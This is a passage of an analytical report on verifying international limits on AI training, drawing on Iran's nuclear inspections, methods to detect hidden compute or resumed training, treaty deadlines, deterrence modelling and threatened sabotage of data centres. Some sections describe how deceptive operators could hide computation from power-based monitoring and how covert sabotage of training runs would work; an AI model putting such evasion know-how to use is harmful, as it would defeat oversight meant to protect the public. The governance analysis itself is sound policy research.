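The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iranian officials say the country has stopped enriching, but its uranium enriched to 60% probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it just before the strikes, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. The full stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten of the agency's significant quantities. The traditional goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but by November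 2026 nobody had checked the stock for 17 months.

Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. It told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location.

The strikes therefore reduced what Iran could do at its known plants but made it much harder for others to learn what it was doing elsewhere. Whether this lengthened Iran's breakout time depends on how much uranium it can recover and whether it has working centrifuges that nobody has found. Any government that used force against an AI project would face a similar loss of access.

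Iran's ambassador to the IAEA says that safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible". According to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026), Iran's nuclear chief said on 29 November that the agency had no right to demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks. Like Iraq in the 1990s, Iran has reason to fear that inspections would help its enemies choose targets, whether or not it is hiding anything. Safety concerns also do not fully explain inspectors' absence from Tehran's research sites. IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran* quotes the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying that inspectors had visited almost all of the undamaged ones in autumn 2025.

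An attempt to trade inspection access for peace has so far produced little. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead. But *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, quoted a spokesman who denied that Iran had made any new commitment.

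The Security Council's rules affected what each response could achieve. Under the 2015 agreement's "snapback" procedure, the old sanctions would return within 30 days of a complaint unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not veto their return, though both dispute that it was legal. Either country can veto new sanctions. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) quotes an analyst who called the September referral "an exercise in futility". Yeni Safak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that when Grossi addressed the council in October, Russia and China voted against putting the matter on the agenda.

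Iran gave inspectors more access in 2003 and 2015, when doing so could prevent or end a penalty. It reduced their access in 2006, 2021 and 2025, after others had imposed penalties or used force. This suggests that threatening punishment is more useful for gaining access than carrying it out, but a threat that nobody ever carries out will not work for long. These are only a few episodes in one country, and Iran had other reasons for its decisions, including changes of government.

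### Restoring compliance

A violator has little reason to correct a breach if the penalties will continue anyway. In 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said Washington did not agree that sanctions on Iraq should end once it met its disarmament obligations. Saddam Hussein could then expect little in return for disarming.

Before lifting its measures, the monitoring side usually wants to know that the banned activity has stopped, that the violator has accounted for what it did and produced, and that inspectors would notice if the activity resumed. The Krasnoyarsk case was simple because satellite images could show the buildings being demolished. Iran can move uranium in containers, so an empty enrichment plant would prove much less.

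The board set out its demands in a resolution of 10 June 2026, published as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran must supply complete information on its nuclear material and the design of its facilities, and give inspectors all the access they need to check it. It must also report new facilities as soon as it decides to build them. Separate Security Council resolutions require it to suspend enrichment. These demands are fairly specific, but the resolution also calls for "all steps deemed necessary by the Agency and the Board", which could be extended indefinitely.

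Bombs may have buried or scattered some of Iran's uranium, so even an honest Iranian account might have gaps, as Iraq's did. A violator that wants to be believed should let inspectors watch it destroy prohibited items, and the monitoring side should decide beforehand how large an unexplained gap it will accept.

Libya shows that a quicker settlement is possible. In December 2003 it announced that it would give up its secret nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It let American and British teams remove centrifuge equipment and documents, and opened its sites to inspectors. The IAEA's board still found it in non-compliance, but praised its cooperation, and the United States lifted most of its economic sanctions during 2004. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, lost power in 2011 after NATO intervened in a civil war, and North Korea has cited this as a reason to keep its weapons. A violator may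 therefore also want assurances about what will happen after it disarms.

Sanctions relief in stages protects both sides. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the IAEA proposed "incremental steps" in November 2026. Iran could, for example, first readmit inspectors to undamaged sites and then declare where its uranium is, receiving some relief after each step. Governments would do best to exchange measures that are about equally easy to reverse. If they permanently gave up the right to restore sanctions for a suspension that Iran could end in a day, Iran could restart with little to lose.

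Governments can also estimate how many clean inspections they need. Suppose they think a violator has a 30% chance of still hiding something, and that each inspection would find it 60% of the time. If the inspections are independent, three clean ones reduce the chance to about 2.7%, and a fourth reduces it to about 1%. Governments that want the chance below 2% could therefore promise to lift the last sanctions after four clean inspections, provided the violator cannot choose where the inspectors look.

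## Evidence of resumed AI training, hidden compute or barred deployment

An inspector can identify hidden uranium with a portable detector, but one who finds a hall full of AI chips still has to learn what they have been computing, unless the agreement simply caps the number of chips.

### Signs of hidden compute

The most direct evidence of hidden chips is a gap between the number factories have made and the number owners have declared. Production is fairly easy to track because few companies are involved. Besides TSMC, the industry depends on three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and on ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026).

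Finding out where the chips went is harder. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research institute Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. A monitoring party could trace more chips than Epoch because it could demand declarations and inspect sites.

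An unexpected shipment often has an innocent explanation. A company with 100,000 chips that replaces 5% of them each year receives 5,000 new ones without adding to its stock. Dealers also keep chips in warehouses, and two offices may record the same delivery under different dates.

New buildings, power lines and cooling equipment are less direct evidence, because they show only that a site could hold chips. How much outsiders can see depends on its size, which Koopmanschap and Barten measure in equivalents of the H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip:

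| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Innocent sites with similar signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size commercial buildings |

In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A building of about 2,000 square metres can hold 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a row of cooling towers beside a building that small is unusual. One program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one.

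A confirmed data centre may not be used for AI, since it could be storing photographs or running a bank's accounts. It is more useful as evidence when analysts compare it with the owner's declaration. If a site has power and cooling for 20,000 chips and the owner has declared 5,000, inspectors have a good reason to visit, though the owner may have built for later expansion.

### Signs of resumed training

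In the first section's example, a data centre's load stayed near its maximum day and night for a week. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training similarly, with thousands of chips running at or near full power for days or months. It adds that the load can fall within seconds towards its idle level, about 20–25% of full power, and recover just as quickly. Inference load varies more irregularly. Sudden drops and recoveries during the week of high load would therefore strengthen the case for training, but a meter that reports hourly averages would not show them.

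A power meter that takes readings more often can detect a pattern typical of AI training. During training, thousands of chips each process some data and then exchange results before they continue. They repeat this about once a second, and their power use falls by roughly 30% during each exchange. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that looks for these repeated drops and tracks them as they speed up or slow down. In simulated five-minute recordings with at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of training runs by operators who were not trying to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. With one reading a second, it detected only 33%.

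There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a method that combines the recordings. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days. With a day of monitoring, it still caught at least 87% of training runs when the simulated operator tried to hide them.

These figures may not hold at a real data centre, because the researchers had no measurements from one. The program also detects any regular cycle, whatever its cause. A long series of tests on a finished model may produce a similar cycle, as may a scientific program that repeats the same calculation. The power controller on an older NVIDIA chip, the A100, produced its own slower cycle. An agreement may also permit small training jobs, which produce the same kind of cycle as a banned run. Kimpson and colleagues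 suggest keeping a list of the cycles that each site's equipment produces, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their instruments.

Sensors closer to the chips give clearer readings but require more access. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), by Gargiulo and Kulp, tested a current probe on the power supply of a single chip. They made 1,610 recordings of 17 AI models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Kimpson and colleagues report that the probe distinguished training from inference and from other work with 97% accuracy.

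Heavy traffic between chips is another sign of training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* notes that large training runs need fast connections between groups of chips. But copying data also creates a lot of traffic, as does inference when a model is too large for one chip. Traffic that rises and falls in time with power use adds less evidence of training than it seems to, because any program that makes all the chips work in step will produce both patterns.

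An agreement could also require the operator to keep records of its work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how monitors could re-run random parts of the recorded work on trusted computers and compare the results. If 1% of the parts are false, 100 random checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and 300 have a 95% chance.

The operator may have reported a result honestly even if the monitors cannot reproduce it. Computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the last digits, so the same work often gives slightly different results on different machines. It would be much more serious if the records described inference but the model had changed. Re-running the work tests only what the operator recorded, so the monitors need another way to detect unrecorded work.

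### Signs of barred deployment

The most direct sign of barred deployment is the public sale of the withheld model. The monitoring party then needs no information about chips, but it must show that the model on sale is the withheld one, because the company may be selling a smaller, permitted model that was trained on similar data and writes in a similar way. Testers could compare the model on sale with a sealed copy of the withheld model if the agreement had required the company to deposit one.

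Internal use is harder to detect. Baker and colleagues point out that tests of public products don't detect private uses, such as cyberattacks or a company's own AI research. Outsiders may notice the effects, such as a company suddenly producing far more software. But these effects may appear only after the harm, and a permitted model or better staff could also explain them.

Inside the company, monitors might find more inference than customer use could explain, or staff accounts with access to the withheld model. Even these signs can be innocent, because the agreement may require safety tests that involve running the model. Small deployments are especially hard to detect. Baker and colleagues expect that their power use could fall within the sensors' margin of error, and that too few people would know about them for whistleblowers to be reliable.

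A released model may also start to behave differently. Suppose testers send it 100 dangerous requests in January and it refuses 95 of them, but in March it refuses only 88. Models' answers vary by chance, and this difference is less than two standard errors, so the model may not have changed. With 1,000 requests each time and the same percentages, the difference would be more than five standard errors, and chance alone would be very unlikely to produce it.

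The testers would still not know the cause. The company may have changed the instructions it adds to each request, replaced a filter or retrained the model. Only retraining would breach a limit on training, but any of the three could breach a promise to keep certain safeguards.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group ways of collecting such evidence into six layers. They designed the layers for large-scale AI, which they define as using thousands of advanced chips over several months. In principle, monitoring parties could use each layer to check whether declared work is described accurately and permitted, whether known computers are doing undeclared work, and whether there are hidden computers.

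| Layer | How it works | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Chips run only approved system software and sign records of their work | Limited versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | Needs development, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Separate meters measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals | Tests on single chips and simulations of whole sites |
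| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations anonymously, possibly for a reward | Usable now |
| Interviews | Monitors question staff about an agreed list of subjects | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and cyber operations | Usable now, without the inspected party's consent |

Chip security features could give the most detailed view of what a chip does, but the monitoring party has to trust the chip's designers and manufacturers. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In November 2026, Kimpson, Baker and Graham wrote in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that monitoring based on chips' own readings depends on tamper-resistant components that did not yet exist.

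*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using network taps to record the time and a digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. If monitors later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic. The taps would not help monitors find an undeclared data centre.

Most of the 2026 work covered here concerns analog sensors. Besides the research on power beats and current probes, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from a newer NVIDIA chip, the H200, to check what operators declare. These studies make it more plausible that outsiders will be able to distinguish training from inference. But none of them tested an outside meter on thousands of working chips, so they do not yet overturn Harack and colleagues' view that rules on data-centre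 computations need years of development.

For now, a monitoring party would have to rely mainly on people. Monitors could also visit declared sites to count chips and install cameras, which MIRI says could begin almost immediately. Baker and colleagues treat inspections and satellite images as supplements to the six layers, because neither could verify an agreement alone. They also warn that a system is about as strong as its weakest part, since a violator will choose the breach monitors are least likely to catch. For example, even excellent meters at every declared site would not detect a hidden site.

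### Accounting for a site's computation

Monitors can look for undeclared work by estimating how much computation a site has done and subtracting what the operator declared:

unexplained operations = (metered energy − overhead energy) / energy per operation − declared operations

Suppose a site with 10,000 A100 chips uses an average of 4 MW over 30 days, including 1.5 MW of overhead (cooling, idle chips and other equipment). The other 2.5 MW comes to 6.48 × 10¹² joules. If each operation takes 2 × 10⁻¹² joules, the chips have performed 3.24 × 10²⁴ operations.

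Monitors can check this figure against the chip count. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format, so 10,000 of them could perform about 8.1 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. The estimate is 40% of that, which is plausible. An estimate above 100% would mean that the monitors had made a mistake, the chips were using a faster number format, or there were more chips than the operator had declared.

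The operator has declared 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which leaves 0.64 × 10²⁴ unexplained. Whether this gap means anything depends mostly on how well the monitors know the energy per operation. In both rows of this table, errors in the meter and the overhead add an uncertainty of 4%:

| Uncertainty in energy per operation | Unexplained operations | Gap divided by its error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | (0.64 ± 0.66) × 10²⁴ | 1.0 |
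| 5% | (0.64 ± 0.21) × 10²⁴ | 3.1 |

With an uncertainty of 20%, the gap could easily be measurement error. The monitors might reduce the uncertainty to 5% by re-running some of the declared work on the same kind of chip and measuring the energy it uses. Measurement error would then be unlikely to explain the gap, but the operator might still have an innocent explanation, such as having repeated work after a crash and declared it only once. Watching for longer would not help much if the estimate of energy per operation is always wrong by the same percentage, because the error would grow with the gap.

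The gap also has to be large enough to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten list one draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and two that would set the limit at 10²⁷. If all the unexplained work belonged to one run, that run would pass 10²⁴ in the second month but take about 130 years to reach 10²⁷. But the same percentage error matters more at a larger site. With 100 times as many chips, even the better measurement would be uncertain by about 2 × 10²⁵ operations a month.

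This calculation assumes that the operator is not trying to mislead the monitors. In a study of compute accounting, Kimpson and colleagues measured how much hidden work monitors could fail to rule out from the power readings of A100 chips if the operator were deceptive. In the worst case, they could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chips could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because chips are faster in some formats than in others. With all the additional checks that the researchers considered, it fell to 5.9%.

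At the example site, 5.9% of capacity is about 4.8 × 10²³ operations a month, so the operator could do that much undeclared work and the accounts would still balance. Power readings alone are therefore weak evidence of compliance if an operator is determined to hide work, though they can still reveal a careless violator.

### Why the evidence is more ambiguous than a missile or an isotope

Inspectors could date North Korea's plutonium because americium builds up in it at a known rate. A chip's energy use has no fixed relationship to the number of operations it performs, and it is even weaker evidence of what those operations are for.

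*Proving the Negative*, a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, places AI between missile silos and biological weapons in how difficult it is to monitor, drawing on a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to distinguish from civilian buildings. Biological weapons are much harder to monitor because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated commercial secrets. A large data centre is as visible as other heavy industry, but the same chips can serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

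Monitors can reduce the ambiguity by inspecting more closely, but this exposes secrets. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, they may want to know how many chips the site has, how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what data they exchange. Monitors could then also learn how an AI company organises its most valuable work and how quickly a country could redirect its chips to military use. Even brief regular reports might reveal the timing of a company's experiments. An adversary could keep the reports and use better AI to learn more from them later, so the inspected party can't be sure how much it is revealing.

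The article argues that monitoring should separate information about whether a party is complying from everything else, and let the inspected party check what the monitors collect, keep and disclose. Baker and colleagues suggest similar protections, such as a secure computer that examines confidential records and releases only a little information, perhaps just whether the records comply. *Proving the Negative* leaves open whether this could work between rival states.

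Governments would then have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither government based its number on seismology. They did not agree, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

The problem is less severe for a cap on chips, because a count exposes less than training records do. But a count is also a weaker guide to what the chips can achieve, especially as algorithms improve, so a run that stays within the limit might one day produce a model the limit was supposed to prevent.

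### Why large runs are still hard to hide

A very large training run needs so many chips, so much power and so many people that it is difficult to conceal all of them. How strong this argument is depends on the limit. The times in this table assume that each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
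|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 290 days |

A site too small for satellites to recognise would need about eight years or more to break a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but a site that resembles a supermarket from above could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as limits become stricter, finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail. They also think a determined state might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult.

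The supply chain also limits how large a hidden site could be. If the roughly one million unaccounted-for chips were all H100-equivalents in one place, they could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days. But the site would need about 1,000 MW, and many of the chips probably belong to small owners who have nothing to hide.

Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named by the developers of GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, all models from 2023 and 2024. Construction and maintenance workers would add to these numbers. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 2% chance of reporting it in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 18% if 10 people know, 64% if 50 know, and more than 99% if 287 know. The real chances could be much lower if the violator chooses loyal staff and watches them closely. AI is also taking over some of the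 work, so fewer people may need to know in future.

If a party resumed training at a declared site, monitors would depend mostly on meters, records and staff to detect it. Power readings could alert them within a day, but a whistleblower might take months to come forward, long after the operator in the first section's example would have finished its halted run.

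## Procedures and time limits for an AI agreement

After the first sign of resumed training, a monitoring party may have only days to find out what is happening. Baker and colleagues suggest five increasingly severe steps for handling ambiguous evidence about AI. They mention drawbacks only for the middle three, so the drawbacks this table lists for the first and last steps are inferences from arms control.

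| Step | What the monitoring party does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Asks the operator to explain | Shows the operator what the monitors have noticed |
| Focused investigation | Checks more chips, records and staff at the suspicious site | More work than monitors could afford at every site |
| More intrusive checks | Obtains more detailed test results, or has people read records and code | Exposes the operator's secrets |
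| Precautionary pause | Has some or all of the operator's chips switched off | Lost business |
| Partial penalty | Imposes part of a penalty, or a penalty with some probability | May punish an innocent operator |

A focused investigation often means doing more of the usual checks. For example, tripling the number of random re-runs makes a false record easier to find but roughly triples the cost. The operator bears part of this burden, which gives it a reason to keep careful records.

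The first more intrusive check is to have a test report a few kilobytes instead of only whether the operator complied. This may help monitors learn why a record looks wrong, but it could also reveal part of an algorithm or some training data. The report would still be too small to contain a copy of a large model, which can take up terabytes. People could also read the records, starting with the operator's own staff. Foreign monitors would read the code only as a last step.

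A pause costs the operator whatever its chips would have earned. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, switching off 10,000 of them costs $480,000 a day. Switching off 100,000 for 20 days costs $96 million. The pause would stop a violation on declared chips but not on hidden ones.

Partial penalties are meant to deter an operator from committing many small breaches, each too ambiguous to punish in full. Suppose each breach is worth 10 to the operator, so five are worth 50 if ambiguous evidence has no consequences. If each ambiguous finding carries a penalty of 15, five breaches leave the operator 25 worse off. But an honest operator whose equipment produces one ambiguous reading a year would also lose 15 a year.

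The steps go from mild to severe, but a monitoring party that is short of time can't always take them in order. If the operator could finish a halted run within days, the monitoring party would have to call for the pause when it asks its first question.

### The deadlines in MIRI's draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI set deadlines for several of these steps in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft treaty would stop the development of superintelligence, which they define as AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last decades, and they concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the treaty.

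The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that is continuously monitored. An Executive Council governs the agreement, and a technical body carries out the daily work. At first, the Council's only members are the United States and China.

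| Event | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Acknowledging another party's concern | 36 hours |
| Providing clarification | 5 days |
| Council's decision on a challenge inspection | None |
| Access to the site after the council calls for an inspection | 24 hours |
| Notice before moving AI chips | 14 days |
| Emergency change to the limits by the head of the technical body | Lasts 30 days without council approval |
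| Updating the register of chips | Every 90 days |
| Notice before leaving the agreement | 12 months |

The five days for clarification are half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and Scher and colleagues think even five days may be too long. A government with credible information can also ask for a challenge inspection without waiting for clarification. During the 24 hours before inspectors enter, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspected and requesting parties must both approve the inspectors. To limit the delay this could cause, the technical body keeps lists of approved people.

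No party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, whoever requests them. This limit protects parties from harassment, but it also means monitors need good leads. If a country has 2,000 supermarket-sized buildings and one of them hides chips, 20 random inspections have a 1% chance of finding it.

If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. They are a last resort, and except in emergencies governments should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A government that uses force must publicly explain its purpose, name its targets and say when it will stop. The other parties promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

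### A veto over inspections

The council must agree unanimously before inspectors can make a challenge inspection, and the draft does not exclude an accused member from the vote. If the United States suspected a hidden data centre in China, China could block the inspection, a finding of violation and any call for sanctions. The United States could do the same if it were accused, and either government could protect a friendly country. Adding members to the council would not help, because each new member would also have a veto.

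Scher and colleagues want a small council so that it can act quickly, and they expect both powers to rely heavily on their own intelligence. The draft requires the technical body to give the two governments everything it learns, unfiltered. Monitors would already be present at declared sites, so the veto matters most for hidden ones. The two powers may not join without a veto. Like any refusal, a veto would be evidence of a violation, though not conclusive evidence.

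Because of the veto, the United States would need China's consent to inspect a suspected data centre in China. It would not need consent to bomb the site, because any party may take Protective Actions on its own if it has credible evidence that another is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The council reviews each attack afterwards, but an attacker on the council could veto a finding against itself.

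The voting rule for chemical weapons inspections would not solve this because it excludes both the requesting and the inspected state. If one member of a two-member council accused the other, nobody could vote. It would be simpler to give each power the right to a fixed number of inspections in the other's territory, say 10 of the 20, without a vote. The annual limit would still prevent harassment. The draft already lets the head of the technical body change the training limits for 30 days in an emergency, and similar authority could cover urgent inspections.

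### How far a run gets before inspectors arrive

A response has to take effect before a violator can break out, so the deadlines are useful only if they are shorter than the breakout time. The breakout time depends on how many chips the violator has and how fast they are.

An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. The slower times in this table assume that it achieves about 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use an 8-bit format and reach half of their top speed in it, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Both estimates assume that all the chips work on one run without interruption.

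The last column assumes that monitors notice the run after one day, wait five days for clarification, get a council decision two days later and enter the site the day after that. The two-day figure is invented because the draft sets no deadline for the council's decision.

| Size of run | H100s | Time at the slower rate | Time at the faster rate | Progress when inspectors enter on day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
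| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | 31–77% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours | Finished |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Finished |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 145 days | 59 days | 6–15% |

Otto and Koopmanschap (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable?*, suggest that every limit on AI may have a breakdown point, a training-run size below which no one can enforce it. The deadlines also have a breakdown point, which depends on how fast the violator can train. A violator reaches 10²⁴ FLOP before the nine days are over if it has more than about 3,200 chips at the slower rate, or about 1,300 at the faster rate. Skipping the clarification request would bring inspectors in on day 4, which is still too late if the violator has 10,000 chips.

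The deadlines therefore allow monitoring parties to catch a run on a fairly small group of chips when it is about to cross the limit, or a very large run that continues far beyond it. They don't allow the parties to stop a large data centre from crossing the limit.

A developer can cross the limit without building a dangerous model. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, developers had already published models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will let developers do more with the same amount of computation. If a model became dangerous only at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a violator with 100,000 chips would cross the limit after seven hours but still need almost 145 days to reach the dangerous level. The monitoring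 party would have missed the crossing but would still have months to respond.

*AI Breakout Time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives another reason for a low limit. Existing models help researchers develop the next ones, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous model may take less time than the fifth before it. A violator needs less time to reach a dangerous model after crossing a high limit than after crossing a low one.

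A low limit becomes less protective if research continues. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 145-day run would take 48 days after one year, 16 after two and about five after three. The nine-day procedure would then be too slow. This is the main reason the draft also restricts research on better training methods. If the restrictions slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, the run would still take 43 days after three years.

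The hardest case is a training run that developers halted when the agreement began. The draft treats any further training of an older model as post-training, which it limits to 10²³ FLOP. The operator in the first section would cross that limit in about eight minutes. It would finish the run in less than 12 days, so inspectors arriving on day 9 would find more than three-quarters of the remaining work done. The finished model might be dangerous, because most of its training took place before the agreement.

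Faster detection would help, but Baker and colleagues estimate that detecting violations twice as fast typically costs about twice as much. They add that saving a few hours may not be worthwhile if questions and political decisions take days. Monitors at a declared site could save more time by having the chips switched off as soon as they see signs of a forbidden run. The draft requires a party that discovers such a run to halt it, and chips must stay off when monitors cannot verify their use. But the technical body decides whether their use can be verified, and either power can veto its decisions. If the chips could run again only when both powers agreed, either power could use its veto to keep them off, but not to block a shutdown.

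### Punishment as AGI approaches

Even a government that expects to be caught may cheat if the punishment would come too late to matter. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon model rival states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans in every kind of mental work. No state can directly observe whether the others comply. Each state first decides how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry beyond what its domestic policy requires. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it chooses to comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

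Sytsma and Moon conclude that restraint depends on domestic oversight. A government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that they have stopped. Restraint can fail even when both sides prefer it, because one doubts that the other will make its industry transparent. Sytsma and Moon suggest that a state might help its rival build domestic oversight, since the side that finds transparency more burdensome determines whether restraint is possible.

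They also find that the threat of punishment deters cheating less as AGI seems nearer. A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the agreement is worth 4 a year to each state until AGI arrives, and a state that cheats for a year gains an extra 5. The other state detects 70% of cheating and responds by ending the agreement permanently.

| Chance that AGI arrives in any year | Average number of further years before AGI | Expected loss from being caught |
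|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 53 |
| 20% | 4 | 11 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.8 |

In the last row, the cheater expects to lose less than the 5 it gains, although detection is as good as before. The threat stops working once the potential cheater believes the yearly chance of AGI is above about 36%, so a government that wrongly thinks AGI is close will be just as hard to deter. Better detection has a limited effect, because in the last row even certain detection would raise the expected loss only to 4.

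Fear can deter some cheating without punishment, because a state that expects a catastrophe to harm it too has a reason not to cause one. Scher and colleagues rely more heavily on this fear, because they think leaders who understood the danger would comply with the agreement and enforce it. According to RAND, fear does not deter a state from cheating to reach AGI first, so detection is still necessary.

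RAND recommends developing penalties and rewards that would apply after AGI arrives and depend on how each state behaved beforehand. States might, for example, agree that a cheater forfeits its share of AGI's economic benefits. It is hard to see who could enforce this against a cheater that already had AGI and the power it brings. The penalty would be more credible against a state that cheated without getting ahead. RAND wants states to prepare these measures early, while the ordinary threat of punishment can still support them.

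### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a faster kind of punishment in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, either by dominating them or by losing control of the AI. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could start with covert interference in a training run and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. States that expect this don't have much reason to race.

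Sabotage has advantages when time is short. It can stop a training run before it produces anything, so it works even if a cheater has little future cooperation to lose. It doesn't require a council vote or much trust between rivals. Large data centres are also hard to hide and easy to damage.

But a government would still have to decide what evidence justifies an attack. Suppose attacking an innocent data centre would do 30 units of harm, including the risk of war, and stopping a dangerous run would prevent 100. The action threshold is then a 23% probability of a violation. A government that fears human extinction might put the prevented harm at 1,000, which lowers the threshold to about 3%. If the base rate of violations is 2%, that government would attack after a signal only one and a half times as probable at a violating site as at an innocent one, and many odd power readings would meet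 that standard. The governments most worried about AI would therefore be the most likely to attack by mistake, and an innocent state would have no reliable way to avoid being attacked.

Supporters can reply that the early forms of sabotage are much milder than an air strike, and that slowing one training run does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. But covert sabotage is a poor warning, because large training runs also fail through faulty hardware and coding mistakes. The target may not realise it was attacked, or may blame the wrong country. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus that people were already wondering whether AI had enabled some recent cyberattacks, which would make it even harder to identify the attacker.

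A target that does recognise the attack may retaliate. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and each would have to guess how far the other intended to escalate. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make clear which acts would provoke which response, and to build large data centres away from cities. Scher and colleagues left the location requirement out of their draft, partly because they think attackers could probably shut down a data centre without much other damage. They may be right about physical damage, but businesses and hospitals far away could depend on the data centre's computers.

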